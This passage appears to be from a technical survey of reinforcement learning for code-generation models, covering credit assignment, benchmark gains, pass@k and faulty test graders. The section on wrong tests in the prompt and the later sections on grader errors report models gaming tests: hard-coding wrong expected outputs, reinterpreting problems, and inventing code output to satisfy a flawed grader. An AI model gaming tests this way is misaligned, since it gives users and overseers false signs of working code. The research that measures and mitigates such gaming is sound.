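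The conflict likely arises because DAPO's rule gives long rollouts their full weight whether they pass or fail. Length should then grow on tasks where the long attempts are the ones that succeed. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule has its own bias. It weights the passing and failing sides of the group by the average length of the rollouts on each side. If failures average 800 tokens and successes 200, the failures count four times as much.

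Their alternative averages over tokens separately within the passing and the failing rollouts, then weights each average by the number of rollouts in that group. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench. At the end of training, GRPO's averaging beat DAPO's in three of the four runs, and the alternative had the highest accuracy in three of the four. Its largest lead over GRPO's averaging was about two points. This is weak evidence for using any of the rules on code, but it suggests checking whether failed programs are longer than successful ones before choosing.

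### Finding the line that went wrong

None of these rules helps with the faulty ≥, because they still treat all the tokens of a rollout alike. RLTF's penalty for the line named in an error message doesn't help either, because a wrong comparison raises no error. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, locate such mistakes by comparing the program with a correct one while both run. Their method, EGCA, works as follows:

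1. A second language model, the debugger, reads a reference solution and lists constraints, such as the kind of loop or data structure to use. The training software adds these to the task description, so that the policy's programs resemble the reference.
2. The policy writes 16 programs and the grader tests them.
3. The software sorts the programs. In training, about 45% were correct, 8% stopped with an error, 12% broke a constraint or were built too differently from the reference, and 35% ran but gave wrong results.
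4. For each program with wrong results, the software takes the first test input that it fails. It runs the program and the reference on that input under identical tracing, which records the values of the variables after each block of code.
5. The debugger lines up the two records and finds the earliest block at which they differ.
6. The tokens of that block share the program's whole advantage, and all its other tokens get zero.

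With the list [1, 3, 3, 5], the two records agree until the programs compare the second 3 with the first. The faulty program counts this as an increase, but the reference doesn't. If the faulty program has 100 tokens, with ten in the block, and the advantage is −0.5, each token in the block gets −0.05 instead of −0.005. Programs that stop with an error are treated the same way, using the location the interpreter reports. Correct programs and those that break a constraint keep the uniform advantage.

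Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Training took 18% longer than with GRPO.

| Tokens that get the advantage | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens (GRPO) | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| The last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| The first difference (EGCA) | 82.1 | 68.9 |

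The gain over GRPO is 3.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3.1 points is about five of them. The prompts for the main baselines also omitted the constraints, so the comparison with a random block is more informative than the one with GRPO. That comparison supports the central idea, since concentrating the advantage on a random block brought almost no gain.

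The results depend heavily on the debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger instead of the usual 7-billion one, the trained policy scored 78.9 and 66.1, slightly below plain GRPO. It still beat this debugger, which solves 70.7% of HumanEval by itself. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy isn't simply copying a teacher, but the policy was already ahead before training, with a score of 78.6. Their other controls are more convincing. In one, training on programs written by the teacher lowered the HumanEval score to 60.9.

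The formulas can also reinforce faulty code. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program with one mistake can score above its group's mean. If it passes nine of ten tests in a group that averages 0.5, its advantage is +0.4, and EGCA assigns all of that advantage to the faulty block. An all-or-nothing reward would avoid this, because a failing program could never have a positive advantage.

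Some mistakes can't be traced to specific tokens because the fault is code that the policy never wrote. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to trace only successes. When a click or other action on a generated page works, the software records which functions ran and adjusts the advantages of their tokens, keeping the page's average advantage unchanged.

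### Teaching the model to predict execution

*CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the advantages uniform and adds a second task. The method is separate from the 2022 CodeRL. It shows the policy programs that failed during training, each with an input and a list of variables. The policy must work out the final value of each variable, and its reward is the fraction it gets right. These exercises make up 40% of each batch. They need no reference solution or second model, and they can be built even from a group in which every program failed.

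A model that can't follow a loop is likely to write faulty ones, and one example shows this problem, which the training is meant to fix. A short loop runs three full rounds and returns 3 during the fourth. When asked for the final values, both the original model and one trained with ordinary test rewards gave the starting values and a result of −1, as if the loop had never run.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CodeRL+ averaged 63.7% on three code-writing benchmarks, compared with 60.9% when trained with GRPO. The gap was much larger on predicting a program's output, which is close to the task CodeRL+ adds to training: CodeRL+ scored 85.0% and GRPO 66.0%. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same starting model with CodeRL+ and EGCA, CodeRL+ scored 81.6 on HumanEval, half a point below EGCA. CodeRL+ is therefore the easier choice for a developer without reference solutions.

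### Credit for each test in a suite

Credit is easier to divide when the parts of a rollout can run separately, as when a model writes a suite of several tests in one rollout. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) scores such suites by *mutation testing*, which makes small changes to a correct program. A test catches a changed version, or mutant, if the test fails when run on it.

Each test gets a score based on the mutants it is the first in the suite to catch. The software subtracts the suite's mean score from each test's score and adds the difference to the advantage of that test's tokens. If three tests are the first to catch six, three and zero mutants, the first test's tokens get a bonus, the second's get no adjustment, and the third's get a penalty. A test that repeats an earlier one is therefore penalized even in a good suite.

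With at most five tests per function, a 4-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of mutants using 2.60 tests on average. The strongest earlier method trained with reinforcement learning caught 31.3% using 4.67 tests. The new method also gives a bonus to suites that no other suite in the group beats on both size and mutants caught, so crediting individual tests accounts for only part of the gain.

### One reward for a whole session

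A coding agent may read dozens of files and run many commands before the grader tests its work. In one training run reported in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 9,600 rollouts contained 455,362 turns, or about 47 for each final reward. If a session finds the right file but then breaks the fix, the single reward counts against both actions. A successful session also reinforces any unnecessary steps it took. Given enough sessions, the policy can still learn which actions tend to precede success, but rare decisions get little reliable credit.

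*MURPHY* (2025) covers short sessions where the model repairs its program after seeing test results. It samples several repairs for each failed attempt and raises the attempt's reward to that of its best repair. An attempt that passes 40% of the tests therefore earns a reward of 1 if one of its repairs passes them all. This credits attempts that are easy to build on, but it also gives a program that needed repair the same reward as one that was right the first time.

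Cui and colleagues reward progress instead. After every action they calculate a score, called a potential:

potential = 0.05 × (share of relevant files seen) + 0.2 × (share of failing tests fixed − penalty for broken tests)

The relevant files are, for example, those that the developers' own fix changed. If any test that used to pass now fails, the penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that now fail. An action's reward is the change in potential since the previous action, plus a small, fading share of later changes.

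Suppose a task has two failing tests to fix and 98 passing tests to preserve. Fixing one of the two adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the reward. Breaking 49 of the 98 subtracts 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.25) = 0.07, and repairing them adds it back. An agent can't gain reward by breaking and repairing the same code, because the changes cancel and the update discourages the breaking action. Rereading a file also earns nothing. The software adds these rewards to a leave-one-out advantage without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the coefficients keep their intended size.

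The software repeats each edit in a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent continues working. This added only about two seconds of delay on average but required an extra sandbox for every rollout. The step rewards still depend on the tests, so if a wrong fix passes them, the agent is rewarded for it sooner and more precisely.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, evaluate an action by replaying the session with a different one, which requires no definition of progress. They choose up to four actions in a session, preferring edits and moments when the policy was uncertain. For each, they restore the environment to its state just before the action, then have the policy take a different action and finish the task. The original action's advantage is the original session's final reward minus the new branch's, so it is 1 if only the original succeeded,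 −1 if only the branch did, and 0 if both ended the same way. A single branch gives a noisy comparison, since the policy might have succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to the action.

They compared this with GRPO and with *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which adds scores from a model trained to judge each step against a rubric. All three methods trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same number of ordinary rollouts.

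| | GPU-hours | Repository issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 188 | 36.4% |
| SWE-TRACE | 233 | 39.1% |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 321 | 41.7% |

The branches take a lot of computation, but GRPO reached only 36.7% with the same training time. The method requires environments that software can restore exactly, so the training set contained only tasks that gave consistent results when rerun.

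### Treating each turn as a separate decision

Cobalt, the method in *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains on one turn at a time, so it doesn't need to assign credit between turns. It applies to contest problems. The model writes a program, sees one public test that the program fails, and writes a new version.

A reference model produces 16 sessions of up to three turns for each problem. The researchers keep sessions with at least one correct program, drop those that are too easy, and cut the rest after each turn. Each piece, with its earlier programs and feedback, becomes a prompt. The policy writes only the next program, and GRPO compares several versions of it using hidden tests, so later turns don't affect the reward.

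The justification is a property called *one-step recoverability*. Each turn produces a complete program, so an ideal programmer could write a correct one next, however bad the previous attempt was. A bad turn therefore loses at most that turn's reward. This assumption is reasonable for contest problems but much less so for repositories, where an agent that hasn't yet found the relevant file can't recover in one action. The method also gives no credit to a program written mainly to learn from the feedback.

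Cobalt raised Qwen3-8B's solve rate on LiveCodeBench after eight turns from 32.3% to 38.5%, although training used at most three turns. After three rounds of revision, the Cobalt-trained model solved 34.9% of problems, compared with 30.5% for the model trained with GRPO on whole sessions. It solved slightly fewer on the first attempt, 26.8% against 28.4%, so its advantage comes from revision. Cobalt also needs less compute for training, because it generates the long sessions once and reuses them.

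### Wrong tests in the prompt

To measure a side effect of this training, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests for a problem, so that no correct program could pass either. They then counted the turns in which a model, shown one of these wrong tests, changed its program to pass it while still passing all the correct public tests.

| | R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
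| Before training | 61 | 229 |
| After training | 196 | 855 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 119 | 85 |

The trained Qwen3 model solved 47.0% of these problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after eight turns, because it gave up correct programs. In 435 of the 855 cases, it hard-coded the wrong answer. In others, it reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong test would make sense. Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, although it earns no reward from the hidden tests, which were still correct. They attribute it to the fact that every test shown during training had been right, so the model had no reason to learn to doubt one.

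Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since the count includes only programs that pass all the correct public tests, and a better model writes more of those. But skill can't explain the drop to 85, which the researchers got by adding 6,894 examples with wrong feedback to the training data while still scoring the programs on correct hidden tests. The new model improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight turns despite the wrong tests, but did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

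## Measured gains on coding tasks

Measuring the gain from this training requires scores from the same model before and after it, under the same test conditions. Four open runs come close to that. All four used GRPO or a close variant and based rewards on test results. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Run | Starting model | Training tasks | Hardware | Benchmark | Before | After |
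|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 12,000 contest problems | 8 GPUs | LiveCodeBench v5 | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepCoder | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24,000 contest problems | 32 H100s, 2.5 weeks | LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| NousCoder-14B | Qwen3-14B | The same 24,000 | 48 B200s, 4 days | LiveCodeBench v6 | 60.8 | 67.9 |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 repository tasks | 64 H100s, 6 days | SWE-bench Verified | 23 | 42.2 |

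LiveCodeBench sorts contest problems by date, so developers can test a model on problems newer than its training tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from public Python projects.

Newer models have surpassed the scores of the small open runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a much larger model, reports 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6. The small runs are still useful because their starting points are known.

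### Contest problems

Luo and colleagues trained DeepCoder from a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. According to The Decoder, 16,000 of the training problems came from SYNTHETIC-1, 7,500 from the verified part of TACO and 600 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench training problems were older than the test problems. Training raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1791 to 1936. Its score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, rose only from 92.0% to 92.6% because there was little room for improvement.

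The improvement on LiveCodeBench depends on how much the model may write. *DeepCoder 14B Preview* gives the scores for three limits:

| Token limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| 32K | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| 64K | 53.0 | 60.6 |

At the lowest token limit, training lowered the score because DeepCoder's longer answers were often cut off. At the highest limit, training raised the score by 7.6 points, while the starting model did not improve beyond 32K. So part of the gain comes from better use of long reasoning, and each answer takes more computation.

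NousCoder's gain also depends on the token limit. With a limit of about 40,000 tokens, Nous Research measured a rise from 60.8% to 63.4%, or about 12 of the 454 test problems. The 67.9% score required twice that limit. Nous Research lists the same baseline for both limits, which suggests that it tested the starting model only once. It also chose among saved versions of the model by their LiveCodeBench scores, which slightly favours versions that scored well by chance.

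The choice of algorithm hardly mattered in that run, as DAPO, GSPO and a modified GSPO all finished between 63.1% and 63.4% at the shorter limit. The data may have been a bigger constraint, since the starting model consistently solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 problems and could learn nothing from them. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports that a harder set of problems produced three times the gain on LiveCodeBench v6 that mainstream training sets did.

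### Repository tasks

Together AI trained DeepSWE for 200 steps on tasks from repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified, and its score on that benchmark rose from 23% to 42.2%. Both scores come from the same training curve, so the 19-point gain can't come from a better *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it.

DeepSWE's headline figure of 59% reflects both reinforcement learning and a second technique, in which the agent makes 16 attempts at each issue and a selection procedure picks one. The procedure combines a model trained to recognise correct changes with tests written by another model. Selection added 17 points, nearly as much as the reinforcement learning. A perfect selector would have reached 71%, the share of issues that at least one of the 16 attempts solved.

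Comparisons with other agents are harder to interpret, because most used different scaffolds. Devstral-Small, for example, scored 46.6% with the OpenHands scaffold. R2EGym-Agent used the same scaffold as DeepSWE and learned by imitating a stronger model. It scored 34.4%, but it also started from an older model than DeepSWE did.

In one failed experiment, Together AI first trained Qwen3-32B to imitate sessions by Anthropic's Claude models. The resulting model scored slightly below SWE-agent-LM, which scored 40.2%, so imitation improved Qwen3-32B almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Adding 100 iterations of reinforcement learning after imitation brought no further improvement. Training on two other sets of tasks also gave only limited gains, often because every attempt in a group failed.

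### What distillation contributes

Training on the output of a stronger model, or *distillation*, can produce much larger gains on contest problems. *rStar-Coder* describes a dataset of solutions with long reasoning, checked against tests. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on LiveCodeBench from 23.3% to 62.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 17.4% to 57.3%.

DeepCoder's starting model was a distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B. The test problems in the two projects may differ somewhat, but distillation clearly accounts for most of DeepCoder's improvement over the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning added the last 7.6 points. A developer with a good teacher model would probably benefit from starting with distillation.

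Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning from a model that had seen no reasoning traces, and used no distillation from other companies' models. Its contest data contained 160,000 problems in 17 programming languages. For repository tasks, it built 265,617 working environments from an initial 102 million GitHub pull requests. It used GRPO and kept its division by the standard deviation. It sampled 128 rollouts per problem and automatically adjusted the upper clipping limit to keep the policy's output varied.

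The finished model solved 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of repository tasks. This score can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, had a single model imitate all three, and then applied a last round of reinforcement learning. The training curves rise over thousands of steps, but the model's size and its earlier training on 30 trillion tokens also contribute to the final scores.

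The same project combined reinforcement learning with imitation. When a run became unstable, the developers trained a fresh checkpoint to imitate about a million reasoning traces from that run. The new model matched the old one's performance, so imitation was enough to preserve the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Pass@k

A rise in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt has two possible explanations. The model may have become able to solve new tasks, or it may solve the same tasks more reliably. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes. If a program has probability p of passing, then

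pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, p is unknown, so researchers usually estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c pass. The estimate is one minus the fraction of all possible selections of k samples that contain no passing program. With ten samples, two passes and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible selections contain no passing program, so the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. Before training, the model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0.001.

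| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61.3% |

The trained model is far better with a single attempt, but the original model is better with 16 or more because it still occasionally produces the second solution.

### New ability or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. On mathematics, code and visual problems, trained models led at small k, but the models they started from overtook them at large k. The code models tested included Code-R1 and DeepCoder. The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

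In a separate mathematics run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. A distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce, while distillation can add new ones.

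Code is in one way a better test of this than mathematics, where a model can guess the right number from wrong reasoning. A program rarely passes thorough tests by luck, although weak tests would inflate pass@k at large k. The evidence from code is limited, however, because the starting models had already been through instruction training or distillation and were not raw base models. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training or work over several turns would change the result.

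Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and up to 1,024 attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps of GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. The reward for code was the fraction of ten tests passed. The results on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, were:

| Attempts | Base model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
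|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| 16 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| 64 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| 256 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| 1,024 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |

The model trained on code gained 12 points on the first attempt and lost under 3 points when allowed 1,024 attempts, a loss of ten out of 377 problems. For most practical uses, the gain far outweighs the loss.

On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised both first-attempt accuracy, from 3.8% to 11.2%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 67%. Cheng and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on prolonged training, which found wider coverage mainly where the starting model did badly.

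A language model sorted the solutions by their main idea. Over 240 questions, the average number of different ideas in 16 answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an idea that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One coding problem was to find places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

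This doesn't prove that the idea was new to the model. A method the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove it either. If training raises the chance of a correct program from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already write the program. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a shift among existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage.

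Other replies use tasks designed to test the question. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) generated families of coding problems, each meant to isolate a particular strategy. It reports *grokking* during reinforcement learning, where a model suddenly begins to generalise after long training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum of tasks that build on one another can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

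Longer GRPO training could plausibly teach a model to solve tasks that no realistic number of attempts would have solved at the start. GRPO can reinforce only programs that it samples, so at first it is very unlikely to learn a solution with a probability of one in a million. But training on easier tasks changes weights that a harder task also depends on, and after many such steps the harder task's solution may become common enough to sample. Whether to call that a new ability or a very large change in odds is partly a matter of definition. The short runs on ordinary contest problems seem mostly to have improved the odds, but they don't show the limit of what longer training can do.

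### How far the gains carry over

Gains on contest problems carry over fairly well to other contest problems. Chen and colleagues, who trained on problems from TACO, tested their models on unused TACO problems and on LiveCodeBench. After eight turns of revision, the scores were:

| Model | TACO, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-8B | 30.0 and 43.2 | 22.7 and 31.7 |
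| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 and 54.5 | 32.3 and 38.5 |

About two thirds of the first model's gain and nearly nine tenths of the second's appeared on the other benchmark. Longer answers can't explain this, because the trained models were limited to 6,000 tokens per answer, while the original models could use 16,000. Liu and Zhang also saw gains on simpler tasks after training Code-R1 on contest problems. Its score on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, rose from 66.7% to 74.3%.

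Transfer between different kinds of tasks is less predictable. In Microsoft AI's runs, training on mathematics, science and contest problems improved results on repository tasks and tool use, but training on those agent tasks did not affect results on single-answer problems. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training alone raised Qwen's LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 35.3%. The same training left Gemma-3-12B almost unchanged on LiveCodeBench and lowered its CodeContests score from 24.4% to 21.0%.

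Training can also damage other skills. Training on mathematics and code lowered Qwen's score for following instructions from 66.2% to 56.7% and its score for using tools from 30.9% to 20.6%. In the same comparison, imitating 40,000 mathematics solutions by a larger model did more harm, and Qwen's LiveCodeBench score dropped to 18.8%.

There is much less evidence on programming languages and libraries absent from the training data. Nous Research trained and tested its model in Python, and Microsoft AI included 17 languages in its training data. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained directly on the rarer languages they were targeting, and Kadam trained directly on unfamiliar libraries. Those runs show that a model can learn a new language or library this way, but they don't test whether skill in one carries over to another.

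## Tests that pass wrong programs or fail right ones

Tests supplied the rewards behind the gains above and most of the benchmark scores, but they misjudge some ordinary attempts at the task. They pass some wrong programs (false passes) and reject some correct ones (false failures). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty graders, defines the rate of false passes as the share of wrong programs that earn the reward, and the rate of false failures as the share of correct programs that don't.

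### Where the errors come from

| Cause | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Every test of a sorting function uses three numbers | False pass |
| Inputs too small | A program that compares every pair of numbers finishes in time on 100 numbers but not on 100,000 | False pass |
| Wrong expected output | The solution that produced the output has a bug | False failure |
| Several valid answers, one stored | The binary-words problem, where reversing either of two words works | False failure |
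| Test stricter than the task | The test requires the exact wording of an error message | False failure |
| Missing file | The test reads a data file that the container lacks | False failure |
| Environment mismatch | The test relies on a different version of Python | False failure |
| Unreliable timing | A busy processor pushes a correct program over the time limit | False failure on some runs |

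Apart from timing errors, these mistakes repeat. A gap in the tests lets the same wrong program through every time.

Overly strict tests are a particular problem in repository tasks because a project's developers write tests to check one specific change, not every possible fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In the other, the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one of them.

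### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong. If the tests reject them all, every advantage is zero and the group does no harm. If the tests accept one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives the other seven −0.38 each, even though one of the seven may be closer to a correct solution. If all eight programs are correct and the tests reject one, that program gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each.

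Hard tasks are the most exposed to false passes because they have few true passes to outweigh them. Let p be the policy's true success rate and f the false-pass rate. If the tests reject no correct programs, the share of passing programs that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + p)

| True success rate | Wrong programs among those that pass, with f = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |
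| 0% | 100% |

If the policy can't solve a task at all, about a third of the groups of eight samples would contain a false pass, and every update from that task would reinforce a wrong program.

By the same arithmetic, random false failures do the most damage on easy tasks, where real failures are rare. Overly strict tests, by contrast, can make an easy task look hard. A policy that solves such a task in most attempts may still have a measured pass rate near zero.

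### How common the errors are

OpenAI's audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked for features the description left out, and the rest had other problems. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, since the audit selected tasks that a strong model had trouble solving. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent-based review found 27.4% of the tasks broken and human reviewers found 34.1% broken. Those figures also include tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

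Developers had checked these benchmarks by hand, but training sets usually get only an automatic check that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely used training set of repository tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Two language models compared every requirement in the bug-related tests with the issue. When either model suspected a requirement was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue. The auditors counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. In a sample used for training, the share was 74% among tasks the starting model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those it sometimes solved.

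The audit still relied on a language model to judge whether an alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the verdicts, and for 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository established the requirement. Adding the missing requirement to the issue provided further support, as the model then solved the task in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. On one task, a single extra sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

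The same audit found that at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, because they broke something that the original code and the reference fix both handled correctly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a lower rate for sessions that other developers had already used as training data. Rajan compared 873 passing patches that differed from the reference fix with that fix by running both on new inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results for a situation that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, and a language model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. One loaded only 400 of the 589 required lexers (components that split source text into tokens). In a second training set, the rate was 5.4%.

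Much of the gap between 26% and 7% probably comes from what each audit counted. The SWE-Gym audit counted any damage to existing behaviour, while Rajan looked only at situations described in the issue and left out cases that seemed harmless.

Smaller tasks have errors too. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of hand-written problems, reports defects in 87 of its first 138 tasks. Repairing them corrected 9% of the verdicts on stored programs. The average score barely changed, because 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

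In *X-Coder* (2026), which uses synthetic contest problems, 5.27% of the tests had the wrong expected result. If these errors were spread at random, about two thirds of all 20-test suites would contain at least one, and an all-or-nothing grader would reject every correct program for those tasks. *X-Coder* instead rewards the fraction of tests passed. A faulty test that every program in the group fails lowers all their rewards equally, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the error. The error remains if some wrong programs happen to give the faulty answer.

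### Random errors and repeated errors

Experiments on noisy rewards give very different results depending on whether the errors repeat. When errors are random, perfect learning remains possible as long as correct answers earn the reward more often than wrong ones, according to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), as summarised by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026).

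Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python tasks. With probability p, their software reversed every test result in a group, and it drew again each time the task came up. Reversing all the results reverses all the advantages, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With 20% noise, the average update is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.890 late in training without noise. Its score stayed within a point of that with up to 20% noise, was 2 points lower with 30%, and dropped substantially with 40%. There were few runs, and the uncertainty range at 20% noise included a loss of nearly 3 points.

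Reversing the test results of individual programs lowered the final score more than reversing those of whole groups. With 10% noise, the score was 0.863 for individual reversals and 0.883 for group reversals. One likely reason is that when all programs in a group have the same result, reversing every result leaves their advantages at zero, but reversing only one creates an outlier with a very large advantage.

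Real graders rarely make errors like these, because their mistakes depend on the program. Egashira and colleagues built such mistakes into a grader for sums of decimal numbers, where they could always check the true answer:

| Error in the grader | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Progress stops early |
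| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When a grader wrongly rejects a format, the model can learn to avoid it. False passes are worse because they reward the model for producing more wrong answers that pass. A model rewarded for the word "Certainly" can still put it before a normal calculation, but the model rewarded for "python" began to write code and make up its output. The overall error rate didn't predict the damage. In one comparison, training collapsed when the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. Accepting them on both sides produced more grading errors but only stopped progress early.

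In that experiment, one trick worked on every question. Gaps in code tests usually differ from task to task, so the policy has less to learn from them. This may be why Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little damage from natural false passes. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training. On held-out tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower, and a gap larger than 0.75 points was unlikely.

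But the reward was faulty. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the larger test set. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and found that about 48% contained real mistakes. In most of the rest, the larger test set was wrong, for example because it used inputs the task doesn't allow. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and false passes did not become more common over the 400 training steps. Longer runs or larger models could behave differently.

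Weak tests did more harm in other code experiments. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers added problems with weak tests. In *Themis* (2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection. The tests accepted so many wrong programs that rewards quickly approached 1. Most groups then had identical rewards and provided no training signal, and the model's average score on three benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.7%.

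### Training on audited repository tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how their SWE-Gym audit affected a coding agent by training a 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks, three times on each. The audited set had the same mix of difficulty as the original. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
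| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with tests added against false passes | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original tasks. This comparison matters more than the gain over the starting model, because even random rewards can raise some models' scores on mathematics.

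A common shortcut is to replace tasks that the model never solves, but this mostly removed faulty tests that had little effect on training. Groups sampled from those tasks nearly always produce no update, so their faulty tests only waste computation. The faulty tests that did affect training were in tasks the model sometimes solved, and these tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that produced an update.

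One task was to add a warning that appears whenever a program uses an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the test required the project's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two matched the text and passed, and four failed only because of their wording. With GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 for matching text the model was never given.

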